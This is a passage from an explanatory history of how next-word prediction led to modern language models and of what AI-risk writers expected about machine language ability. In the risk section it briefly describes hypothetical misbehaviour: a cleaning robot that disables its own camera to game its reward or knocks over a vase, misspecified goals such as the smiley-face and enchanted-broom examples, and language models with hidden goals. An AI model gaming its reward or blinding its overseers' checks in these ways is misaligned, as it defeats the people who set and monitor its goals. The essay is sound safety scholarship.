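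Another objection was that the best compressors contained almost no knowledge. Rhatushnyak's programs belonged to a family called PAQ, which combines the predictions of many small models. Most of these models search the file for earlier occurrences of the last few characters. Mahoney acknowledged that the common compression methods didn't model anything above the level of words. In May 2009 a PAQ-style program compressed the Wikipedia file to 1.28 bits per character, just below Shannon's upper figure for people, but it was no closer to holding a conversation. The comparison is loose because about a quarter of the file is tables, links and formatting, which are easier to predict than prose, but it still shows that a score close to a person's was a poor sign of human-like ability.

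Both objections were good reasons to doubt that the contest would lead to AI, but weaker reasons to doubt that prediction could, because they concerned programs too small to learn much. Mahoney called it "an open question" whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. He answered the question of whether his benchmark would lead to AI with "That is not known."

### Forerunners, 2015 to 2017

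The researchers who came closest to the later breakthrough mostly had a more practical aim. They wanted to learn from plain text, which is nearly free, because labelled examples, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative, are expensive. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Andrew Dai and Quoc Le of Google first trained a recurrent network on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or to read a passage and then reproduce it. They then used the trained network as the starting point for one that classifies text. This worked better than starting from random numbers and set records on several tests. *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) applied the method to networks that turn one text into another, starting them from two separate language models.

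In May 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published the essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. He had trained networks to predict the next character of Shakespeare's plays, a textbook on algebraic geometry and the source code of Linux. The code the networks generated had matching brackets and sensible indentation but did nothing useful. He and two colleagues also found single units inside such networks that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks, or how far along the line it was. Karpathy expected recurrent networks to become an important part of intelligent systems.

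In April 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that a single unit in a neural network tracked sentiment, an aspect of meaning. They had trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes. Training took a month on four graphics processors, and the reviews carried no labels marking them as favourable or unfavourable.

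Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal numbers, using labelled sentences from film reviews. The classifier got 91.8 per cent right on a standard test, against 90.2 per cent for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. With about a dozen labelled examples it matched some earlier systems trained on the full set of thousands, and with a few hundred it beat all of them.

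Most of this ability came from a single unit. On a separate set of film reviews, that unit alone distinguished positive reviews from negative ones with 92.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.9 per cent for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable reviews.

They called it an open question why the network had formed such a unit, and suggested that sentiment helps to predict the text of a review. As a rough calculation, suppose a review contains ten words that could equally well be favourable or unfavourable, such as "great" or "awful". A model that doesn't keep track of the reviewer's opinion needs about one bit for each of these choices, or ten bits in total. A model that keeps track needs about one bit for the opinion and almost none for the later choices, which saves about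 nine bits. The network needed about 520 bits for the average review, so the saving is less than 2 per cent. Sentiment was therefore a small part of the prediction task, as the objection about trivial detail implied, but with enough reviews even a small saving was enough for training to find.

On a large set of Yelp business reviews, the network scored 95.2 per cent, slightly below a simple method that counted short phrases, and it improved very little with more labelled examples. It also did poorly at judging how similar two captions were in meaning. Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained on product reviews to understand captions, and recommended training on a wider mix of text.

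They concluded that ordinary language modelling was "sufficient to learn high-quality representations", or internal summaries of text that are useful for other tasks. The claim was not about general intelligence. A few months earlier, Ilya Sutskever, one of the three, had listed language among the later uses of a general learning algorithm. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), he used compression in 2023 to explain why learning from unlabelled data works. The 2017 paper doesn't make that argument. It mentions the Hutter Prize text only as an example of a data set too small for the paper's purpose, because results on it depend mostly on preventing a model from memorising the training text.

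### Language models as compressors

Delétang, Hutter and their colleagues returned to the old idea in 2023 with models that were already large. They gave each compressor a billion bytes each of Wikipedia text, small grey patches cut from photographs, and recorded speech. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the models.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
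|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2, used in 7-Zip | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| Small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion numbers | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla also beat PNG and FLAC, formats that engineers designed for pictures and sound, which reached 58.5 and 30.9 per cent. Its developers had trained it on web pages, books and code. It compressed each chunk of picture or sound by picking up the patterns in the first part and using them to predict the rest. The small transformer had nothing to fall back on except the habits of Wikipedia, and it more than doubled the size of the files. Prediction of text had thus produced a fairly general ability to find patterns, but only in a large model with varied training. (The paper's summary gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent.)

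These compressors are not yet practical. The database researchers Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain of "painfully low inference speed", and Schmidhuber and Heil reported a similar problem with their own method in 1996.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) tested something closer to Mahoney's original claim. It compared how well various language models compress text from outside their training data with their average scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The scores rose almost in a straight line as compression improved, which Mahoney would have expected. But larger models trained on more text tend to do better at both, so the pattern doesn't show that better compression causes higher scores.

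## How did text prediction become the base for other abilities?

Recurrent networks, such as the one with the sentiment unit, were slow to train because they had to process a text in order. In June 2017, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a design without this limit in *Attention Is All You Need*. They called it the transformer and tested it on translation.

### What attention does

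An early word can also fade from a recurrent network's running memory before it matters. A transformer connects each word directly to the others through an operation called attention. For every word it calculates three lists of numbers. The query works like a search request, the key like a label that the request may match, and the value holds the information that a match passes on. The full operation is

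Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score, which is high when the two match. Dividing by √d keeps the scores small enough for training to work well. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving weights that add up to 1.

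To predict the next word after "She took the violin out of its case and began to", a trigram model can use only "began to". The example below gives hypothetical scores at the last word for just three of the earlier words.

| Word | Score | e to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 3 | 20.1 | 0.84 |
| case | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| she | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

The output is 0.84 times the value of "violin", plus 0.11 times the value of "case" and 0.04 times the value of "she". Most of it is information about the violin, which makes "play" a likely next word. The formula does not favour nearby words.

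Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these operations in parallel in each layer and stacked several layers. Where the network had to predict a word, they set the scores of all later words to minus infinity so that it couldn't copy the answer. They also added numbers to each word to mark its position. Without these numbers, a transformer could not distinguish Bar-Hillel's "the pen in the inkstand" from "the inkstand in the pen."

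Attention compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. But a graphics processor can make them all at once, while a recurrent network has to process the words one after another. In English-to-French translation, a transformer scored 41.8 on BLEU after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. The best earlier single system scored 40.56 and used about five times as much computing.

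### One model for many tasks

In 2017, people who wanted a program to answer questions or sort reviews usually trained a new network on thousands of labelled examples. During 2018, four groups showed that it worked better to train a network to predict text first and then adapt it. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) took an LSTM language model and continued its training on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. Their system, ULMFiT, beat highly engineered systems on six text classification tests.

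*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. It describes ELMo, a system built from LSTMs trained on about 30 million sentences to predict words in both directions. Peters and colleagues fed the networks' internal numbers into existing programs, including one that answered questions by marking the answer in a Wikipedia passage. That program scored 81.1 on a standard test called SQuAD without the extra numbers and 85.8 with them. To save computing, they had halved the width of Google's best LSTM, and their version predicted words less well, with a perplexity of 39.7 against 30.0 (lower is better). Adding ELMo to existing programs still set records on all six tasks they tried.

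In June, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, introduced GPT-1, which used a transformer in place of the LSTM. They trained it for a month on the text of a few thousand books, then fine-tuned it for each task. By OpenAI's figures, it beat the previous best score on 11 of 14 tests. One of these, ROCStories, asks for the right ending to a short story. In one example, Karen's new roommate takes her to a concert, which Karen finds exhilarating, and the choice is whether they become good friends or Karen hates her roommate. To handle this story, Schank's group would have had to write a script about concerts. GPT-1 scored 86.5 per cent on ROCStories, compared with the previous best of 77.6.

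In October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced Google's BERT in *BERT*. They hid 15 per cent of the word-pieces in a text and trained a transformer to predict them from the words on both sides. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, BERT scored 80.5 and GPT-1 scored 72.8. Part of the gain came from BERT's larger size, but a smaller version with almost the same design and size as GPT-1 also did better than GPT-1. Devlin and colleagues thought it critical to train on whole documents instead of the shuffled sentences in Google's older benchmark.

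BERT soon became the standard starting point for language research. Its one drawback, which seemed minor at the time, was that it was poorly suited to writing. BERT filled a gap using the words on both sides, but text that is still being written has no words to the right yet.

### Tasks without training

GPT-1 predicted each word using only the text before it, so it could continue any text. OpenAI found that this ability let it do some tasks without fine-tuning. To have GPT-1 classify a film review, the researchers added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. The model was right about 80 per cent of the time.

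According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and was trained only to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. OpenAI reasoned that ordinary text already contains examples of many tasks. Some pages quote a French sentence and then translate it, and others put a question above its answer. People on forums write "TL;DR" before a summary of a long post, and GPT-2 would try to summarise an article if someone typed "TL;DR:" after it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper on GPT-2, argued that nobody could make labelled data sets fast enough to cover every task.

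GPT-2 was not good at most of these tasks. It scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, more than 30 points behind the best fine-tuned systems, and it correctly answered only 4 per cent of a set of real search questions. Its stories sometimes included fires burning under water. OpenAI expected scores to rise with more computing and text, and within a year its researchers had a formula for how prediction error falls as both increase.

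### What a larger model buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that a simple formula predicted the cross-entropy, as long as the model had plenty of text to learn from. With N parameters it is

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Here L is in nats, units of about 1.44 bits, and the perplexity is e to the power of L. For a model of GPT-2's size and one of 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, the formula gives

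1.5 billion: (58,700)^0.076 = 2.30 nats, a perplexity of about 10

175 billion: (503)^0.076 = 1.60 nats, a perplexity of about 5

So multiplying the number of parameters by 117 should reduce a model's uncertainty at each step from the equivalent of 10 equally likely word-pieces to 5. The figure for the larger model is an extrapolation, since Kaplan and colleagues had not trained a model that large.

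Doubling the number of parameters lowers the cross-entropy by only about 5%, and halving the cross-entropy would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. But unlike the trigram models that Rosenfeld described, these transformers kept improving throughout the range tested. A company could estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how best to use more computing. With ten times as much, they recommended training a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. The recommended balance between model size and text turned out to be wrong. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion word-pieces, beat a model four times its size that had used the same amount of computing on less text. *From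 Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats scaling laws as descriptions of particular experiments, not as theorems. The laws also predict only how well a model will predict text on average, not which tasks it will be able to do.

### Examples instead of training

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the ability to do tasks without fine-tuning would also grow with size. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, the researchers instead put the examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. If the prompt pairs "bread" with "pain" and "cheese" with "fromage", then ends with "milk", the most likely next word is "lait". The model's parameters don't change, and the next user can give it a completely different task. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning.

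| Test | Instruction only | One example | As many as fit, usually 10 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

Given only an instruction, GPT-3 scored 26 points higher than GPT-2 on CoQA. Its best TriviaQA score beat every fine-tuned system that also had to answer without looking anything up. Larger models generally benefited more from examples in the prompt. GPT-3 still did badly on some reading comprehension tests and some tests of whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model was learning a new task from the prompt or recognising one from its training.

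Researchers at the time expressed some surprise at these developments. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that pretraining followed by fine-tuning "works surprisingly well", and in 2019 that GPT-2 gave "surprising results" from prompting alone. A 2021 Stanford report described in-context learning as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". It was not specifically trained for, but it was partly anticipated, because OpenAI had seen weak versions of the ability in GPT-1 and GPT-2 and trained GPT-3 largely to find out whether it would improve. Few people outside OpenAI had expected it to improve as much as it did.

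### Instructions and human preferences

GPT-3 continued text, which isn't the same as doing what someone asks. It might respond to a question with a list of similar questions, since web pages contain such lists. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google rewrote about 60 existing data sets as plain instructions with correct responses and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them, a method called instruction tuning. On kinds of task they had left out of the fine-tuning, the model beat GPT-3 in 20 of 25 tests when neither was given examples in the prompt.

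OpenAI added human judgment in InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second network to predict these rankings.
3. They used reinforcement learning to make the model produce responses that the second network scored highly.

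The last step also penalised the model for drifting too far from its earlier probabilities, a safeguard that Facebook's negotiating programs had lacked.

People preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2 per cent of the computing used for pretraining, so it is unlikely to have taught the model much about the world. It mostly made the model's existing knowledge easier to get at. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method.

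### Why language and not something else

In the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) called these systems "foundation models", meaning models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They thought "language model" was too narrow, because researchers were already using the same approach on images and protein sequences. They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hid the fact that the model is unfinished until somebody adapts it. The word "foundation" also served as a warning that any flaw in the model passes to everything built on it.

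Language was the first foundation partly because people had already written down the results of many other abilities. Programmers publish code with comments explaining it, mathematicians publish proofs, and recipes are written plans. A model that predicts the next line of a program will do better if it learns some programming. Kaplan and colleagues opened their paper with this point, writing that "the vast majority of reasoning tasks can be efficiently expressed and evaluated in language".

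Text also needs no simulator. It gives a model something to learn from at every word, whereas an agent in Universe might never earn a reward. Bommasani and colleagues thought robotics was behind because nobody had enough data of the right kind.

An instruction to a language model is more text to continue, so one model can be given any task that a person can describe. Photographs, like text, are plentiful and need no simulator, but nobody can ask a model that predicts only pictures to sort them by age. DeepMind's Atari program also had no input through which anyone could give it a new goal. I think the ability to take instructions in text is the most important of the three reasons, though it would matter little without the other two.

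### Programs, mathematics and tools

In 2021 OpenAI announced Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. OpenAI tested both models on 164 short programming problems and ran each answer to check it. GPT-3 solved none of them, and Codex solved 28.8 per cent at the first attempt. Code is a kind of text, so this gain still came from text prediction. Developers later added reinforcement learning, which suits programming because a computer can run a program's tests and give the reward automatically.

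The best public measurement of what reinforcement learning adds comes from mathematics. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had only been through pretraining and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model was rewarded for correct answers and had no worked solutions to imitate. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

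So most of that final score depended on the later training, but the later training depended on the earlier training on text. A network with random parameters would almost never produce a correct answer, so it would have almost no reward to learn from. The agents that clicked at random on web forms had the same problem. The systems that reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 olympiad problems also combined the two kinds of training.

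A language model can also use a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, by writing a request in a fixed format. Another program carries out the request, and the result goes back into the text. In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta used prediction to teach this skill in a system called Toolformer. A language model inserted possible requests into ordinary passages, and the researchers kept a request only if its result made the following words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting passages. With 6.7 billion parameters, Toolformer beat GPT-3 on several sets of arithmetic word problems, mainly because it had learned when to use the calculator.

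### Robots

Google's SayCan, from 2022, picks a robot's next step by multiplying two numbers for each action the robot knows. One is the probability that the language model gives to the action's description as the next step. The other is the robot's estimate of the probability that the action would succeed from where it is. If somebody has spilled a drink, the language model might give 0.5 to "use the vacuum cleaner" and 0.4 to "find a sponge". If there is no vacuum cleaner in the room and the robot has a 0.9 chance of finding a sponge, the products are 0 and 0.36, so it looks for the sponge. In tests on 101 requests, SayCan chose a suitable series of steps for 84 per cent, and the robot carried them out successfully for 74 per cent.

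Hunt and colleagues also describe some language models that write the program controlling a robot, and others that write the reward for a second system, which learns the movement by trial and error in a simulation. Engineers used to write these rewards.

Vision-language-action models go further and produce the movements themselves. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, started from a model trained on web text and images. Its developers wrote each robot movement as a string of eight whole numbers, representing details such as the change in the hand's position and the grip, and trained the model to predict these strings as if they were words. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, it succeeded 62 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for an earlier model without the web training. The web training taught it no new movements, but let it apply the ones in its robot data to more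 things. Robot data still limits what these models can do, as Physical Intelligence's trials in 2025 also suggested.

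## When did writers on AI risk expect language to arrive?

Some writers were warning that advanced AI might be dangerous long before robots such as RT-2 could follow a request in English. They worried mainly that a machine much more capable than people could do enormous harm, perhaps even cause human extinction, if its goals conflicted with human ones. Before 2019 most of them wrote little about when computers would learn to talk, because they were concerned with what a machine would do after it had overtaken people. A few stated which abilities they expected first. Others only implied an expectation through the machines they imagined, which is weaker evidence of what they believed.

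### Code before English

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He first wanted to build a superhuman machine and later became one of the best-known people warning against building one. Around 2000 he was planning a "seed AI", a program that would improve its own code and use its new abilities to improve it further.

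In June 1999 a reader asked Yudkowsky whether his seed AI would start learning in a simple simulated space or go straight to three-dimensional vision and natural language. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, replied that an AI does need something to sense, but that code is already an environment "richer than any of us have ever seen". A year later Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, described a sense for code modelled on the brain's visual cortex. It would notice small features of a program, then larger ones.

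*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) lists the steps in more detail. The program would form a symbol for "three billiard balls", then one for "three", and eventually one for "number". It would combine symbols into simple thoughts and learn to choose its own, and it might also learn tic-tac-toe. Later it would rewrite itself in machine code, the raw instructions a processor carries out, and from then on the work would look "more like teaching and less like programming". Mastering English isn't one of the milestones, though the teaching would presumably need some shared language. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides intelligence into code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, and also has no level for language.

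Yudkowsky's leaving language off a list doesn't prove that he expected it late. In April 2001 a reader, Jim Fehlinger, complained that he couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky considered language what intelligence is made of or only a by-product. Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Re: Contextualizing seed-AI proposals* with a joke about having got past the debate.

The plainest statement that language would come late is in a June 2002 mailing-list exchange between Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, and a correspondent who argued much as Yudkowsky had. *RE: Seed AI* (Goertzel, 2002) quotes the correspondent without naming them. The correspondent expected that, at every stage of its development, an AI would be much better at understanding code than at understanding what people say. They argued that an AI can experiment on code and see the result at once, that code doesn't refer to an outside world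 the AI has never encountered, and that the AI can find its own solutions instead of matching a human one. Human language, they argued, depends on concepts suited to human senses, which the AI may not have.

Goertzel, by contrast, expected machines to hold conversations before they could program. He thought programming takes very complex inferences, which is why most people can't do it, while ordinary conversation needs broad knowledge but fairly simple thinking. English speakers seldom need to nest one "every" inside another, he wrote, as in a sentence about the pet name every girl has for every man's dog, but programmers use structures like that all the time. He meant conversation good enough to communicate, in which the machine asks questions about unfamiliar subjects. He thought a machine would imitate a person perfectly only when it was far beyond human level, because simulating another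 mind is harder than being oneself.

Goertzel was right about the order, but only narrowly. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs in 2020, about a year before Codex could write short working programs. Codex learned from code that people had published. Goertzel had come close to this idea when he pointed out that people learn to program largely by reading other people's code, but he expected an AI to pick up such knowledge by working on problems with people in shared surroundings. He kept to that plan in a 2012 roadmap to human-level AI, written with colleagues, whose test scenarios included a preschool, unfamiliar video games, story comprehension and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

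Others working on general AI at the time wanted the same kind of learner. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Peter Voss defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, and thought a machine should learn through its senses and by exploring and experimenting.

### Bostrom's short step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom began with a similar picture. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He took his lower estimate of the necessary computing power from Moravec's calculation about the retina. With enough computing power, he wrote, a machine could learn as a child does, from adults and from the objects around it. It would perceive through video cameras, microphones and touch sensors, and respond through robot limbs and a speaker. He did not list text among the inputs. He mentioned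 Cyc as the main alternative, but thought that feeding facts to a program by hand would convince few sceptics.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reported that people now often considered common sense and natural language understanding AI-complete. He wrote that anyone who created an AI that understood language "as well as a human adult" would in all likelihood already have one that could do everything else people can do, or be "a very short step" from it. This equivalence also implies an order of arrival, because if it holds, there would probably be no long period in which machines understand language well but can do little else.

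Bostrom's book combined several small surveys that asked experts when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Bostrom thought they put too little weight on later dates. If adult-level language and general ability arrive almost together, the median answers also imply about an even chance of language by 2040.

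Bostrom knew that narrower language programs already worked. He described machine translation as imperfect but good enough for many uses, and he listed IBM's Watson, which beat the best human *Jeopardy!* players, among superhuman game players. He also drew a lesson from chess that might have made him more cautious about language. People had once supposed, not unreasonably, that a program would need general intelligence to play chess at grandmaster level, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. Bostrom suggested that a simple algorithm might also be enough for general reasoning or a key part of programming, but he didn't suggest this for understanding language.

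Later in the book, Bostrom used Watson to illustrate how quickly a machine might gain knowledge. According to Yorick Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he imagined extending such a system to take in the whole Library of Congress, which would make it at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks, who had worked on language and computers for decades, objected in a May 2019 lecture that Watson did not understand the texts it searched. He attributed its win partly to pressing the buzzer faster than people can, and called its methods shallow techniques from the 1990s, polished for a decade. He thought the real question was whether a machine should represent what a text means in symbols or in some statistical form, and that AI researchers were still divided over it. GPT-2, which represented text entirely in numbers, had come out three months before the lecture.

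In *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell listed language and common sense among the breakthroughs still to come. He thought a machine that could read would quickly get through everything people have ever written. The difficulty was that a reader needs knowledge to understand a text, and most of that knowledge is in texts. This is Bar-Hillel's problem of the encyclopedia, but Russell treated it as something research could solve. He did not claim that language had to come last.

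### Cleaning robots and enchanted brooms

Much of the other writing on risk offers examples but no statements about language. The best-known example is from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016. They imagined a robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, switch off its own camera so that it can't find any more mess, or push a wet mop into an electrical socket. The robot gets its goals from a reward, like a program trained to play Atari games, and nobody in the main examples tells it to be careful of the vase.

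The cleaning robot example proves little about what Amodei and his colleagues expected, because a robot with a mop is easy to picture and reinforcement learning was then the most prominent way of training agents. Amodei later helped lead the development of GPT-3. But the example fits the research of the time. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano and others used Atari games and simulated robots to test a method for training a program from people's judgments of its behaviour. One of the robots learned to do a backflip. OpenAI later used this method on language models to make InstructGPT.

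In his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI for a general audience, wrote that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test, meaning one for children of about six. To show that progress can look slow almost until the end, he also took the history of computer Go, added fifty years to each date, and imagined machine intelligence following the same path. In this scenario, which was not a forecast, machines improve at translation and driving from 2020 to 2050, seem vaguely like a young child by 2047, are still less intelligent than a clever adult in late 2065, and are far beyond Einstein by 2066. An editor later added a note to the page saying that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could write poetry and computer programs.

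Alexander also warned readers against imagining AIs as brilliant engineers with no social skills. He argued that persuasion is a skill like any other, so a superintelligence might be a superb talker. He and others who made this point were describing a machine that had already surpassed people, so their point is consistent with expecting language to arrive late.

Yudkowsky (2006) opens his chapter on AI as a global risk by warning that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He criticised a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to teach machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and gestures, and to make that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Here, too, the machine learns what people want from how they look and sound,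 and nobody considers having it read about happiness.

In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for many years, described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this fairly realistic, because the objective Mickey gave the broom left out everything else he cared about. A programmer in a story like this has to write the goal down precisely. Bostrom had similarly pictured software development as a programmer specifying "a formal criterion of what counts as success" and an AI searching for anything that meets it.

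*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an essay posted about ten years after Bostrom's book, compares this picture with how people now use models such as Claude. Users describe the program they want in ordinary words, and the model usually works out what they mean. The essay concedes that language models may have hidden goals of their own. So its objection rules out one of Bostrom's routes to disaster, a badly written formal goal, in everyday use of such models, but leaves others open.

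### What the surveys asked

Surveys give a better idea of what was widely believed than examples do, but few of them asked about language separately. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI when a machine would pass a Turing test, complete third grade, do research worthy of a Nobel prize, and go beyond human level. The respondents agreed that the superhuman stage would come last but disagreed about the order of the others. One thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than passing for a person, which would require a machine to imitate human distractions that are no use to a scientist. Turing had similarly noted that a machine trying to pass for a person would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

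Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first, with 48 per cent. About 40 per cent chose neural networks, 36 per cent large data sets and 35 per cent systems with bodies. Learning from text was not on the list. Neural networks and large data sets, the main components of language models, each had substantial support, but nothing in the questions prompted respondents to connect the two with language.

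The most detailed answers come from a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016 and published in 2017. They wrote to researchers who had presented papers at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. For each task, the table gives the median date by which respondents thought it had a 50% chance of being feasible, and roughly when AI systems did it.

| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
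|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | not yet |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | by about 2023 |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | about 2024 | 2021–2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2022–2023 |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | no confirmed case |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | about 2050 | 2025 |

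The dates in the last column depend on the standard used. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals, but others found that judges who read whole articles still preferred the human translations. The date for the Putnam contest, a hard exam for American and Canadian undergraduates, is based on DeepSeek's report that a model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems.

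These researchers did not hold the strong form of the claim that language would come last. They expected decent translation and school essays within ten years, but their median date for a machine that beats people at every task was about 2061. That leaves about 35 years between a good essay and general intelligence, whereas Bostrom had described the step as very short. Their forecast for essays was only a few years too late. Their forecast for mathematics was too late by more, and their forecast for laundry was too early, since they expected it before any of the language tasks in the table. Robots could fold T-shirts well by early 2026, but were still several times slower than people.

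Experts in the survey also expected AI to write a bestseller 23 years after it could write an essay, so their forecast for when "language" would arrive depends on how demanding the task is.

### Early dates and an unchanged order

A few people predicted good conversation earlier than most but didn't expect it to come before other abilities. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil regarded the test as a sign of full human-level intelligence, so he expected other human abilities to arrive by then too. In writing about the goals and dangers of superhuman AI, Goertzel's 2002 message is one of the few clear predictions that useful conversation would come first. The researchers who expected text prediction to lead to intelligence, such as Mahoney, mostly weren't writing about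 risk.

### What MIRI had argued

After GPT-4 came out in 2023, several people asked whether MIRI's writers should now be more optimistic. The researcher Matthew Barnett made the most careful case that they should, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He focused on what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is how to give a machine a function that can score any outcome about as an ordinary person would. He stressed that he was not accusing MIRI's writers of thinking an advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

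An old example of Yudkowsky's shows why this looked hard. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. A device that grants exactly that might throw her out of the building. The wish left out that she should be alive and unhurt, and every correction leaves out something else. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting human preferences safely from a model of a person would be "no easy task".

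Barnett argued that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving this. It could judge whether a described outcome was good or bad nearly as reliably as an average person, and people could use its judgments as the scoring function. Barnett agreed that making a machine care about the scores was a separate problem, which MIRI had always considered hard. But he thought MIRI's writers had presented both problems as hard, and that the first now looked easier.

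In a footnote, he guessed that MIRI's writers were pessimistic because they had expected machines to understand language only just before reaching general intelligence, too late for anyone to use the ability to make the machines safer. His evidence included a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". The remark is a slogan, but it is about as strong a version of the claim as anyone in this literature endorsed.

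Rob Bensinger of MIRI has called it a common misunderstanding that the institute's case relied on AIs being bad at language. He argued that even if a wish-granting device could converse well, its makers would still have to get the right content into its goals. Yudkowsky wrote that he had always expected a superintelligence to be very good at predicting what people would write. MIRI's technical agenda supports them. In a passage that Barnett himself quotes, it warns that building a system that can work out what its makers intended isn't enough. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, for example, but they use contraceptives anyway.

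But Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict" that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 "so early", for example before it could match people at science in general. He wrote that this had changed some of their models of AI. So both sides accept that these writers expected language later than it came, but they disagree about how much of the argument for danger depended on that expectation.

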